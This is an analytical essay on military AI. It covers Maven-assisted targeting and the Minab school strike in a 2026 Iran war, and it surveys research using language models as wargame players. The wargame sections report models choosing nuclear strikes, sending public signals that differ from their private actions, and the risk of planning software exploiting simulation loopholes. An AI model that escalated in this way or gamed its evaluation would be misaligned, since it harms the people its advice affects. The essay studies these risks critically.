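1. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with a yellow box.
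2. An analyst checks the label.
3. The software ranks the aircraft and missiles that could make the strike by time, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Staff used to do this with eight or nine separate systems. Language models let them ask questions in plain words and look for patterns in thousands of detections. During the Iran war, the model they used was Anthropic's Claude.

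The Army forecast Maven's effect well in exercises. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before Maven. Exercises can measure how long a staff takes to do its work, just as those of the 1930s could measure how fast a tank column moved.

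The pace slowed after the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Breaking Defense quotes the Pentagon's AI chief giving the same total. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's number. Some accounts give 13,000 for the first month, or for American and Israeli forces together. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that strikes settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

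Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's target list in advance. AI also speeds up only part of a campaign, finding targets and making decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that this part takes 80 percent of the time needed for a strike, and loading, flying and repairs take the rest. If software does the first part ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if the first part took no time at all, the factor would be only 5. The supply of munitions is another limit. Boot (2026) notes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the Army fired its entire stock of the new Precision Strike Missile.

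### Speed and the length of the war

Before and during the war, officials claimed that speed would decide the outcome. In a 9 January memo from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins". He judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor in April, argued that cutting the time between finding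 and hitting a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

None of them named a date or a result that anyone could check. Hegseth was also writing mainly about adopting AI faster than rival countries, rather than winning a war quickly. The officials' estimates of how long the war would take are easier to score, but the officials did not give AI as the reason for them.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
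|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Trump: attacks for four to five weeks | The main bombing campaign lasted 38 days, or 5.4 weeks |
| 15 March | White House aide Kevin Hassett, citing the Pentagon: a war of four to six weeks | Undecided after nearly 39 weeks |
| 31 March | Cooper: about 20 more days to complete the operation | Trump agreed to a ceasefire a week later |

The first comes from the timeline that Sherman (2026) compiled for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the second from Fortune (2026), and the third from The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief Developed Two-Week Air Campaign to Cripple Iran's Missiles* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. Trump's estimate was off by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4 for the first campaign. Hassett's forecast of the whole war was too short by a factor of at least six, and that factor is still growing.

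Cooper later said that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his 31 March estimate, which implied a campaign of about 52 days. The bombing stopped after 73 percent of that time, which agrees fairly well with Cooper's statement in July that forces had left 20 percent of their designated targets unstruck.

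Many accounts leave out that remaining fifth. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that by July the list of targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), was narrower. Cooper was referring to two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed, and he suggested the next step could be to go back and hit the rest of the original list. Trump was still considering renewed strikes in late October, according to Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options* (2026). Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

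### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157, and the Arms Control Association put the toll at more than 170.

The school building had once belonged to the military base next to it. Defense One (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the school got its own fence some time between 2013 and 2016. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst's note never reached the people who chose the targets because their systems were not connected.

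Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school differ. In March, people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error and outdated data. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that old intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings accurately but names only AI in its headline. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion that a human made the final call, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

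If the reports are right, better image recognition would not have saved the school in Minab, because records described it as part of a base and software could still have recommended it as a target. A forecast based on recognition tests would therefore have missed the error. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI which simply copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of mistake.

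The exercise figures show that working faster leaves less time to challenge an assumption. Twenty people working round the clock on 1,000 targets a day could give each target 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give it 48 hours. The real headquarters had more staff and had worked on many targets beforehand, so the time per target was surely more than 29 minutes, but each cut in staff reduces it.

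Armed forces had some earlier evidence from American strikes in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of Maven in those strikes and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Since Minab, Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, has tightened its procedures and begun using AI to check intelligence as well, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Outsiders could judge whether this works only if the command published its error rates before and after the change.

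### Whether the tools worked

A common view of the war is that the AI worked but the strategy failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Boot quotes James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary: "Targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy." Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the war as another failure of strategic air power in which AI made no difference.

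The war's outcome fits this verdict. The forecasts were most wrong about what Iran's new leaders would accept, and no improvement in targeting could have helped Washington estimate that. AI's speed also brought real gains. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time to get warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

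But the claim that "the tools worked" rests largely on how many targets were struck, not on what the strikes destroyed. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that a confidential CIA assessment found Iran kept more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers and missile stocks after six weeks of bombing. Cooper told senators in May that the published numbers were "not accurate" and that Iran's defence industry was down by 90 percent. He also acknowledged at that hearing that Iran could still strike its neighbours, but called this capability "very moderate, if not small", according to Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026). If the CIA was right, the targeting fell short as well as the strategy, at least against the weapons Iran most needed to keep fighting.

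According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, so these rates may be too low for 2026. But crews hide missile launchers, so a rate measured on ordinary objects is probably too high for launchers.

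### Weapons with no combat record

Hegseth's January memo also set up projects for capabilities that no armed force has used in a large war. Swarm Forge is to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is to develop AI for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third project is to speed up simulations. Each had six months to produce a first demonstration.

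Forecasts about autonomous weapons depend almost entirely on what the forecaster assumes. In 2020 RAND researchers described a wargame set in a future where several countries had many of these weapons, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. That result follows from two assumptions, that the weapons react before anyone can stop them and that commanders leave them free to do so. The game helps identify what could go wrong under those conditions, but it is not evidence of how likely they are.

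For a large swarm, at least four assumed values drive the result:

- **How many drones there are.** By Boot's figures, the US military fielded 16,000 drones of all kinds in 2026 and wants 300,000 by 2027, nearly 19 times as many. Ukraine plans to build seven million in 2026.
- **How many get through.** Ukraine shoots down more than 90 percent of the Shaheds that Russia launches. Of 1,000 drones, 100 get through at 90 percent and only 50 at 95, so a small error in the defenders' rate doubles or halves the damage.
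- **Whether the drones fail separately.** If each of 100 drones has a one in ten chance of getting through, the chance that none does is about one in 38,000. If there is also a one in five chance (an invented figure) that a software fault or a new jammer stops them all together, the chance of total failure is more than 20 percent. Drones that share the same software are more likely to fail together than drones with separate pilots.
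- **How long the figures stay valid.** In Ukraine, a hit rate for one drone against one defence has been usable for one to three months.

Developers of an AI that plans campaigns need a way to tell good plans from bad ones. Without a war, they have to use a simulation, and a program that searches for winning plans will find the simulation's faults as readily as the enemy's weaknesses. Human analysts exploited such a fault in a 1970s US Army model, where they won by building an army of howitzers. A program that tries a million plans would find such a loophole sooner, and officers might mistake it for an original idea.

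Hegseth's memo could make these forecasts harder to test. Any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate AI" will face a funding review, but testers need some exercises without AI to tell what difference it makes. The memo also requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy and how short their cycles are. It calls for measures of "mission impact" too, though speed is easier to measure, as it was in Iran. But it directs developers to get new software to operators, collect their reactions within days and update it faster than the enemy adapts. The same loop helped escort crews in the Atlantic, and it could help here if the operators are fighting a real enemy.

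### A forecast with a range

A simple model can illustrate a disagreement in July 2026 between Cooper and General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US officer. Cooper argued that a heavy air campaign would destroy enough of Iran's missile force that fewer interceptors would be needed. Caine worried that the stock of interceptors was already too low. Which of them is right depends partly on how well the attackers can recognise launchers.

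Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy has 200 mobile launchers, each of which fires one missile every four days. The defenders have 2,400 interceptors and fire two at each missile. On the first day they use 100, close to the 106 Patriots a day that Boot's figures give for the war's first 16 days. Each day, AI-guided drones pass over one launcher in ten. If the AI recognises the launcher, the strike destroys it half the time. With r as the recognition rate, the enemy loses this share of its remaining launchers every day:

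d = 0.10 × r × 0.5

The number of missiles it has fired after n days is:

50 × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) ÷ d

The uncertain parameter is r. In the Pentagon's old figures, it ranges from 30 percent for Maven in bad conditions, to 60 percent overall, to 84 percent if the software matched human analysts.

| Recognition rate | Launchers lost per day | Launchers left after 38 days | Interceptors run out |
|---|---|---|---|
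| No hunting | 0 | 200 | Day 24 |
| 30 percent | 1.5 percent | 113 | Day 30 |
| 60 percent | 3 percent | 63 | Day 42 |
| 84 percent | 4.2 percent | 39 | Never |

A planner who used only the middle figure would report that the defence lasts six weeks, but across the full range it might last a month or indefinitely. Even at 84 percent, the enemy runs out of launchers only after firing about 1,190 missiles, which leaves the defenders with only about 20 interceptors.

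If the planner needs the stock to last 40 days and thinks the three rates equally likely, the chance that it will is two in three. The Brier score would be 0.11 if the stock lasts and 0.44 if it does not. The forecast depends on whether r is above or below 57 percent, only three points from the middle rate of 60 percent. Distinguishing 57 from 60 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 1,000 trials, and those trials would have to use launchers that crews had hidden as carefully as they would in war.

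The enemy can also change the rate r. If its crews put out decoys after two weeks and cut r from 60 to 30 percent, the interceptors run out on day 37 instead of day 42.

The CIA's estimate offers a rough check on the range. If three-quarters of the launchers survive 38 days, Iran loses about 0.75 percent of them a day, which in this model means a recognition rate of 15 percent, half the lowest rate in the range. The interceptors would then run out on day 27, three days later than with no hunting. Poor recognition is only one possible explanation. Iran may have repaired or dug out launchers, the drones may have passed over fewer of them, or the strikes may have destroyed fewer of those they hit. The model fixed each of these factors at a single value.

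## Language models as the players in a wargame

Most wargames happen only once, partly because gathering the players is expensive. Some researchers now use language models as players instead. These programs, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. A model can play a crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, but it is unclear whether its choices resemble a government's.

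### How a game runs

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models of 2023 in a design that later researchers have adapted. A game went like this:

1. A prompt, the text a researcher gives to a model, set the role. Eight copies of one model each ran an invented country with a history and aims loosely taken from a real one. The prompt told each copy that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.
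2. The prompt also listed 27 permitted actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.
3. On each turn, which stood for a day, each copy wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions and sent any messages it liked.
4. The adjudicator worked out the results. Fixed numbers raised or lowered each country's military strength and other measures, and a separate language model summarised what had happened.
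5. The summary went into the next turn's prompt, and the game ran for 14 turns.

Rivera and colleagues ran ten games for each model in each of three opening scenarios. They scored every action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose by a factor of 2.6, and it launched about one nuclear attack per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks for 7 percent of its actions. The researchers called the study a proof of concept, and developers have since replaced all five models in it.

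Using language models as players lets a researcher change one factor and hold the others constant. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each decided only the last of ten rounds in a nuclear crisis. The first nine rounds were always the same, and only the language of the prompt varied. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A comparison of human players could not isolate the effect of language in this way, because Japanese and English speakers would also differ in upbringing.

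Using a model as the adjudicator adds another risk because, as Matlin (2026) points out in *Position*, text written by models then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the game. If a player sends ships to "deter" an enemy and the adjudicating model writes that they opened fire, the other players respond to an attack the player did not order.

### Models against human players

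Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran one of the first large comparisons of human and language model players. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The later and generally more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for ten and nine actions, respectively.

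The simulated teams also lacked the variety of real ones. The model's choices did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The discussions it invented had what Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony".

Newer models still often choose differently from people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and options that American MBA students had used in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. Three of the simulations had a second round, where the models matched the students 16 to 33 percent of the time. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. The models therefore did no better than chance in the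 second round. The study seems to have had only one group of students per country, so there is no measure of how often two human groups would have agreed.

Matching students is a weak standard, since students are not governments either. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) asked specialists whether a model played like Russia. In November 2025 an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés, in a scenario where a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt told the model to weigh Russian priorities and the interests of Russian institutions, and penalised escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned oil exports from the Arctic and staged video to make the boarding look like aggression.

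The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability, but they found the model too rational and predictable. It made no nuclear threats and raised the pressure one step at a time whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty on escalation and partly to the text that models learn from, which tends towards reasoned consensus. The prompt had also described Russia as a set of institutions without saying how Putin takes risks. In the first Ukraine game of 2022, a human player anticipated an odd choice by the Kremlin, the kind of move the experts found missing here.

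### Where the escalation comes from

The best-known experiment of 2026 produced the opposite behaviour. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

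At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident raised a lower choice to the top of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3 percent chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

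Payne's figure of 95 percent is the share of games that included a nuclear strike, and long games give players many chances to launch one. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 95 percent of games would include at least one. With a 2 percent chance, almost half still would. Payne's result is alarming, but it does not mean that a model asked for advice once would recommend a strike 95 percent of the time.

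League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar violence when they set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. Their models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and set their own aims. The models avoided war, even after the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in a game rather than from a tendency in the models. Earlier, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had attributed escalation to the models' training text, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down.

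| Game | How the model moved | Aims or pressure in the prompt | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Chose from 27 actions | National aims, some in conflict | At most 0.2 percent of actions, or 7 percent for the base model |
| Payne | Chose from 30 actions | Rival powers, often with a deadline | Used in 95 percent of games |
| League and Dawson, two versions | Wrote its own moves | None set | Test explosions at most |
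| League and Dawson, third version | Wrote its own moves | Red told to win the dispute | Used |
| Wolfe | Wrote its own moves | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Never threatened |

The results in the table fit League and Dawson's idea, but the games differ in too many ways to settle whether it is right, and League and Dawson ran each of their own versions only a few times.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it put the same 151 scenarios to eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ran from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The models had the same options, so the choice of model alone can change the rate almost threefold. The rate also depended on which state the model advised,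 and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

The prompt's wording can also push every model in the same direction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland in which a prompt that encouraged coercion made all eight models escalate more, and one that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation. The model, prompt and scenario therefore all affect the results, and League and Dawson go too far if they mean that the model hardly matters. They propose an experiment that could measure the effect of the game's design. It would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary whether the model picks from a list and whether the game sets the model's goal. With 100 runs of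 each of the four combinations, a difference between nuclear use in 20 percent and in 40 percent of games would be clear.

### A thousand runs of the same mistake

Repeating a game removes one kind of error, because a single run is a poor guide even to what the same model will do next time. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and on the crisis questions all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time.

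Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would attack in 20 percent of crises of a certain kind, but a model playing that government attacks in 50 percent. The bias is 30 percentage points. The random error after n runs is:

random error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The typical total error combines the two:

total error = √(random error² + bias²)

| Runs | Random error (points) | Bias (points) | Total error (points) |
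|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 30 | 33.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 30 | 30.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 30 | 30.04 |

After 1,000 runs, the analyst can report that the government attacks in 47 to 53 percent of crises. The range is narrow, but the true figure is far outside it. League and Dawson compare this error to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes every weighing of the same steak wrong by the same amount.

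Using several models helps only where their biases differ. If eight models share a bias of 20 points and each has a further bias of about 15 points in a random direction, averaging them cuts the further bias to about 5 points but doesn't reduce the shared 20. The models probably share much of their bias because they are trained on much of the same text. Solopova and colleagues found that models agreed slightly more with one another than with people, and all eight models moved in the same direction in the Greenland game.

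Human groups differ from one another more than language models do, which may be why repeated role-playing by students gave good forecasts in Green's experiments. Lamparth and colleagues could not reproduce this variety by changing the personalities in the prompt. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how odd people are.

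An analyst can measure a model's bias only by comparing the model with an outside reference. History is the obvious reference for conventional crises, but none exists for nuclear war.

### Why past crises are a weak test

A language model's training data usually includes the outcome of any historical crisis it replays. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. WarAgent, a project described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), nevertheless used language models as players to replay both world wars. *From Script to Stage* (2025) reports a replay of the Cuban Missile Crisis that its designers scored by how closely the decisions resembled the real ones. A model can score well on that measure by reproducing what was in its training data. When the designers made the simulated Kennedy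 a consistent hardliner, the game led to limited fighting, but nobody can know whether the real crisis would have done so too.

Even a faint memory of what happened makes a model's forecasts look more accurate. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate the effect of memory moving a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If a forecaster with no memory of the outcome gives a 20 percent chance to an event that then happens, the Brier score, a measure of error, is 0.64. If memory moves that forecast halfway to the truth, to 60 percent, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.16.

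Telling a model to ignore what it learned later does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, but Zhang and Stadie found that this fails too. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after their training ended, and four still showed the pattern that auditors take for leakage, because a model has more information about the months close to the end of its training. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly where the training data end, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question.

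A fair test avoids the problem by using events that have not happened yet:

1. Fix the version of the model and cut it off from later news.
2. Write the questions and briefings before the events, and leave a dated copy with an outsider.
3. Have the model play all the parties many times, and turn the share of games with each outcome into a probability.
4. Put the same questions to human players, and to the same model without a game.
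5. Score everyone when the answers are known.

The comparison in step 4 matters because a model might forecast just as well when a researcher asks it directly, which would make the game unnecessary.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the Iran war that began on 28 February 2026, after the models were trained. They chose 11 moments up to 6 March, gave the models only news published before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models did better on economics and logistics than on politics. The day before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the chance that Washington would rely on diplomacy or sanctions. Once the war began, the models generally predicted, wrongly, that Iran would attack only military targets, as many human experts had.

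The test has gaps, some of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. The models answered as analysts and did not play Iran or the United States, so this was not a wargame. All 42 questions concern one war, so one error about Iran's intentions could make many answers wrong. The researchers also chose the moments and questions after the war had started. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written with hindsight can give away outcomes, and that news reports seldom cover things that did not happen.

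Each model in Payne's games also predicted its opponent's next move. On a ladder that ran up to 1,000 points, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline were off by 85 points on average. In one game with a deadline, Claude was winning with one turn left and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead made an all-out nuclear threat and won. Claude had relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, much as American officials in 2026 relied on Iran's restraint in 2025.

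### Tools on offer

Military and commercial interest in these games exceeds what this evidence supports. IQT, an investment firm that works with the CIA, has built Snow Globe, a trial platform on which language models play open-ended wargames or assist human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes how intelligence officers used it to try out AI assistants in unclassified games. Those games tested how officers work with the software, which doesn't require predicting a war. The company WarPaths offers SAGE, a set of single-player games on national security. Wargaming Weekly reviewed them in December in *Am I ready to run NATO after playing these AI-powered solo wargames?* (2026).

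People who make or use language models for wargames tend to promote their speed and scale. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargame designer, reports that models can now draft scenarios, help with adjudication and play a "decent (not perfect)" enemy. The designer mainly hopes to run a scenario thousands of times before people play it. Those runs can show which outcomes the rules allow, which is useful to know before an expensive human game, but not how likely the outcomes are in a war, because repetition doesn't remove bias.

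The defence company Lockheed Martin promotes ACES, a more conventional simulation. Neubert (2026) describes watching a demonstration opposite NATO headquarters in *As Warfare Evolves Virtual Wargaming Opens Up New Avenues For Militaries*. Simulated defenders firing ATACMS missiles failed to stop a landing on a Pacific island. With the newer Precision Strike Missile and better sensors, they destroyed the force before it reached the beach. Lockheed makes both missiles. Because the second run changed both the missile and the sensors, the demonstration does not show how much each contributed, even within the simulation.

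There is little public evidence that any of these tools can forecast a war. Wolfe's report, among the most candid evaluations, measured how plausible experts found the model's play but had no real crisis to compare it with. Matlin argues that no game run by language models should inform war plans or policy until its users can show auditors why it is safe to rely on. Until then, the proper use of such games is to look for faults in the AI systems that may one day advise commanders. Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and have models prepare scenarios, suggest enemy responses and sort the notes afterwards.

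*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that American Marines and other service members would play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, then review their games with help from a language model. If the organisers publish every move, the tournament could provide many human games against the same opponent, which earlier comparisons lacked. The games would still not show whether a real enemy would fight the way the AI does.
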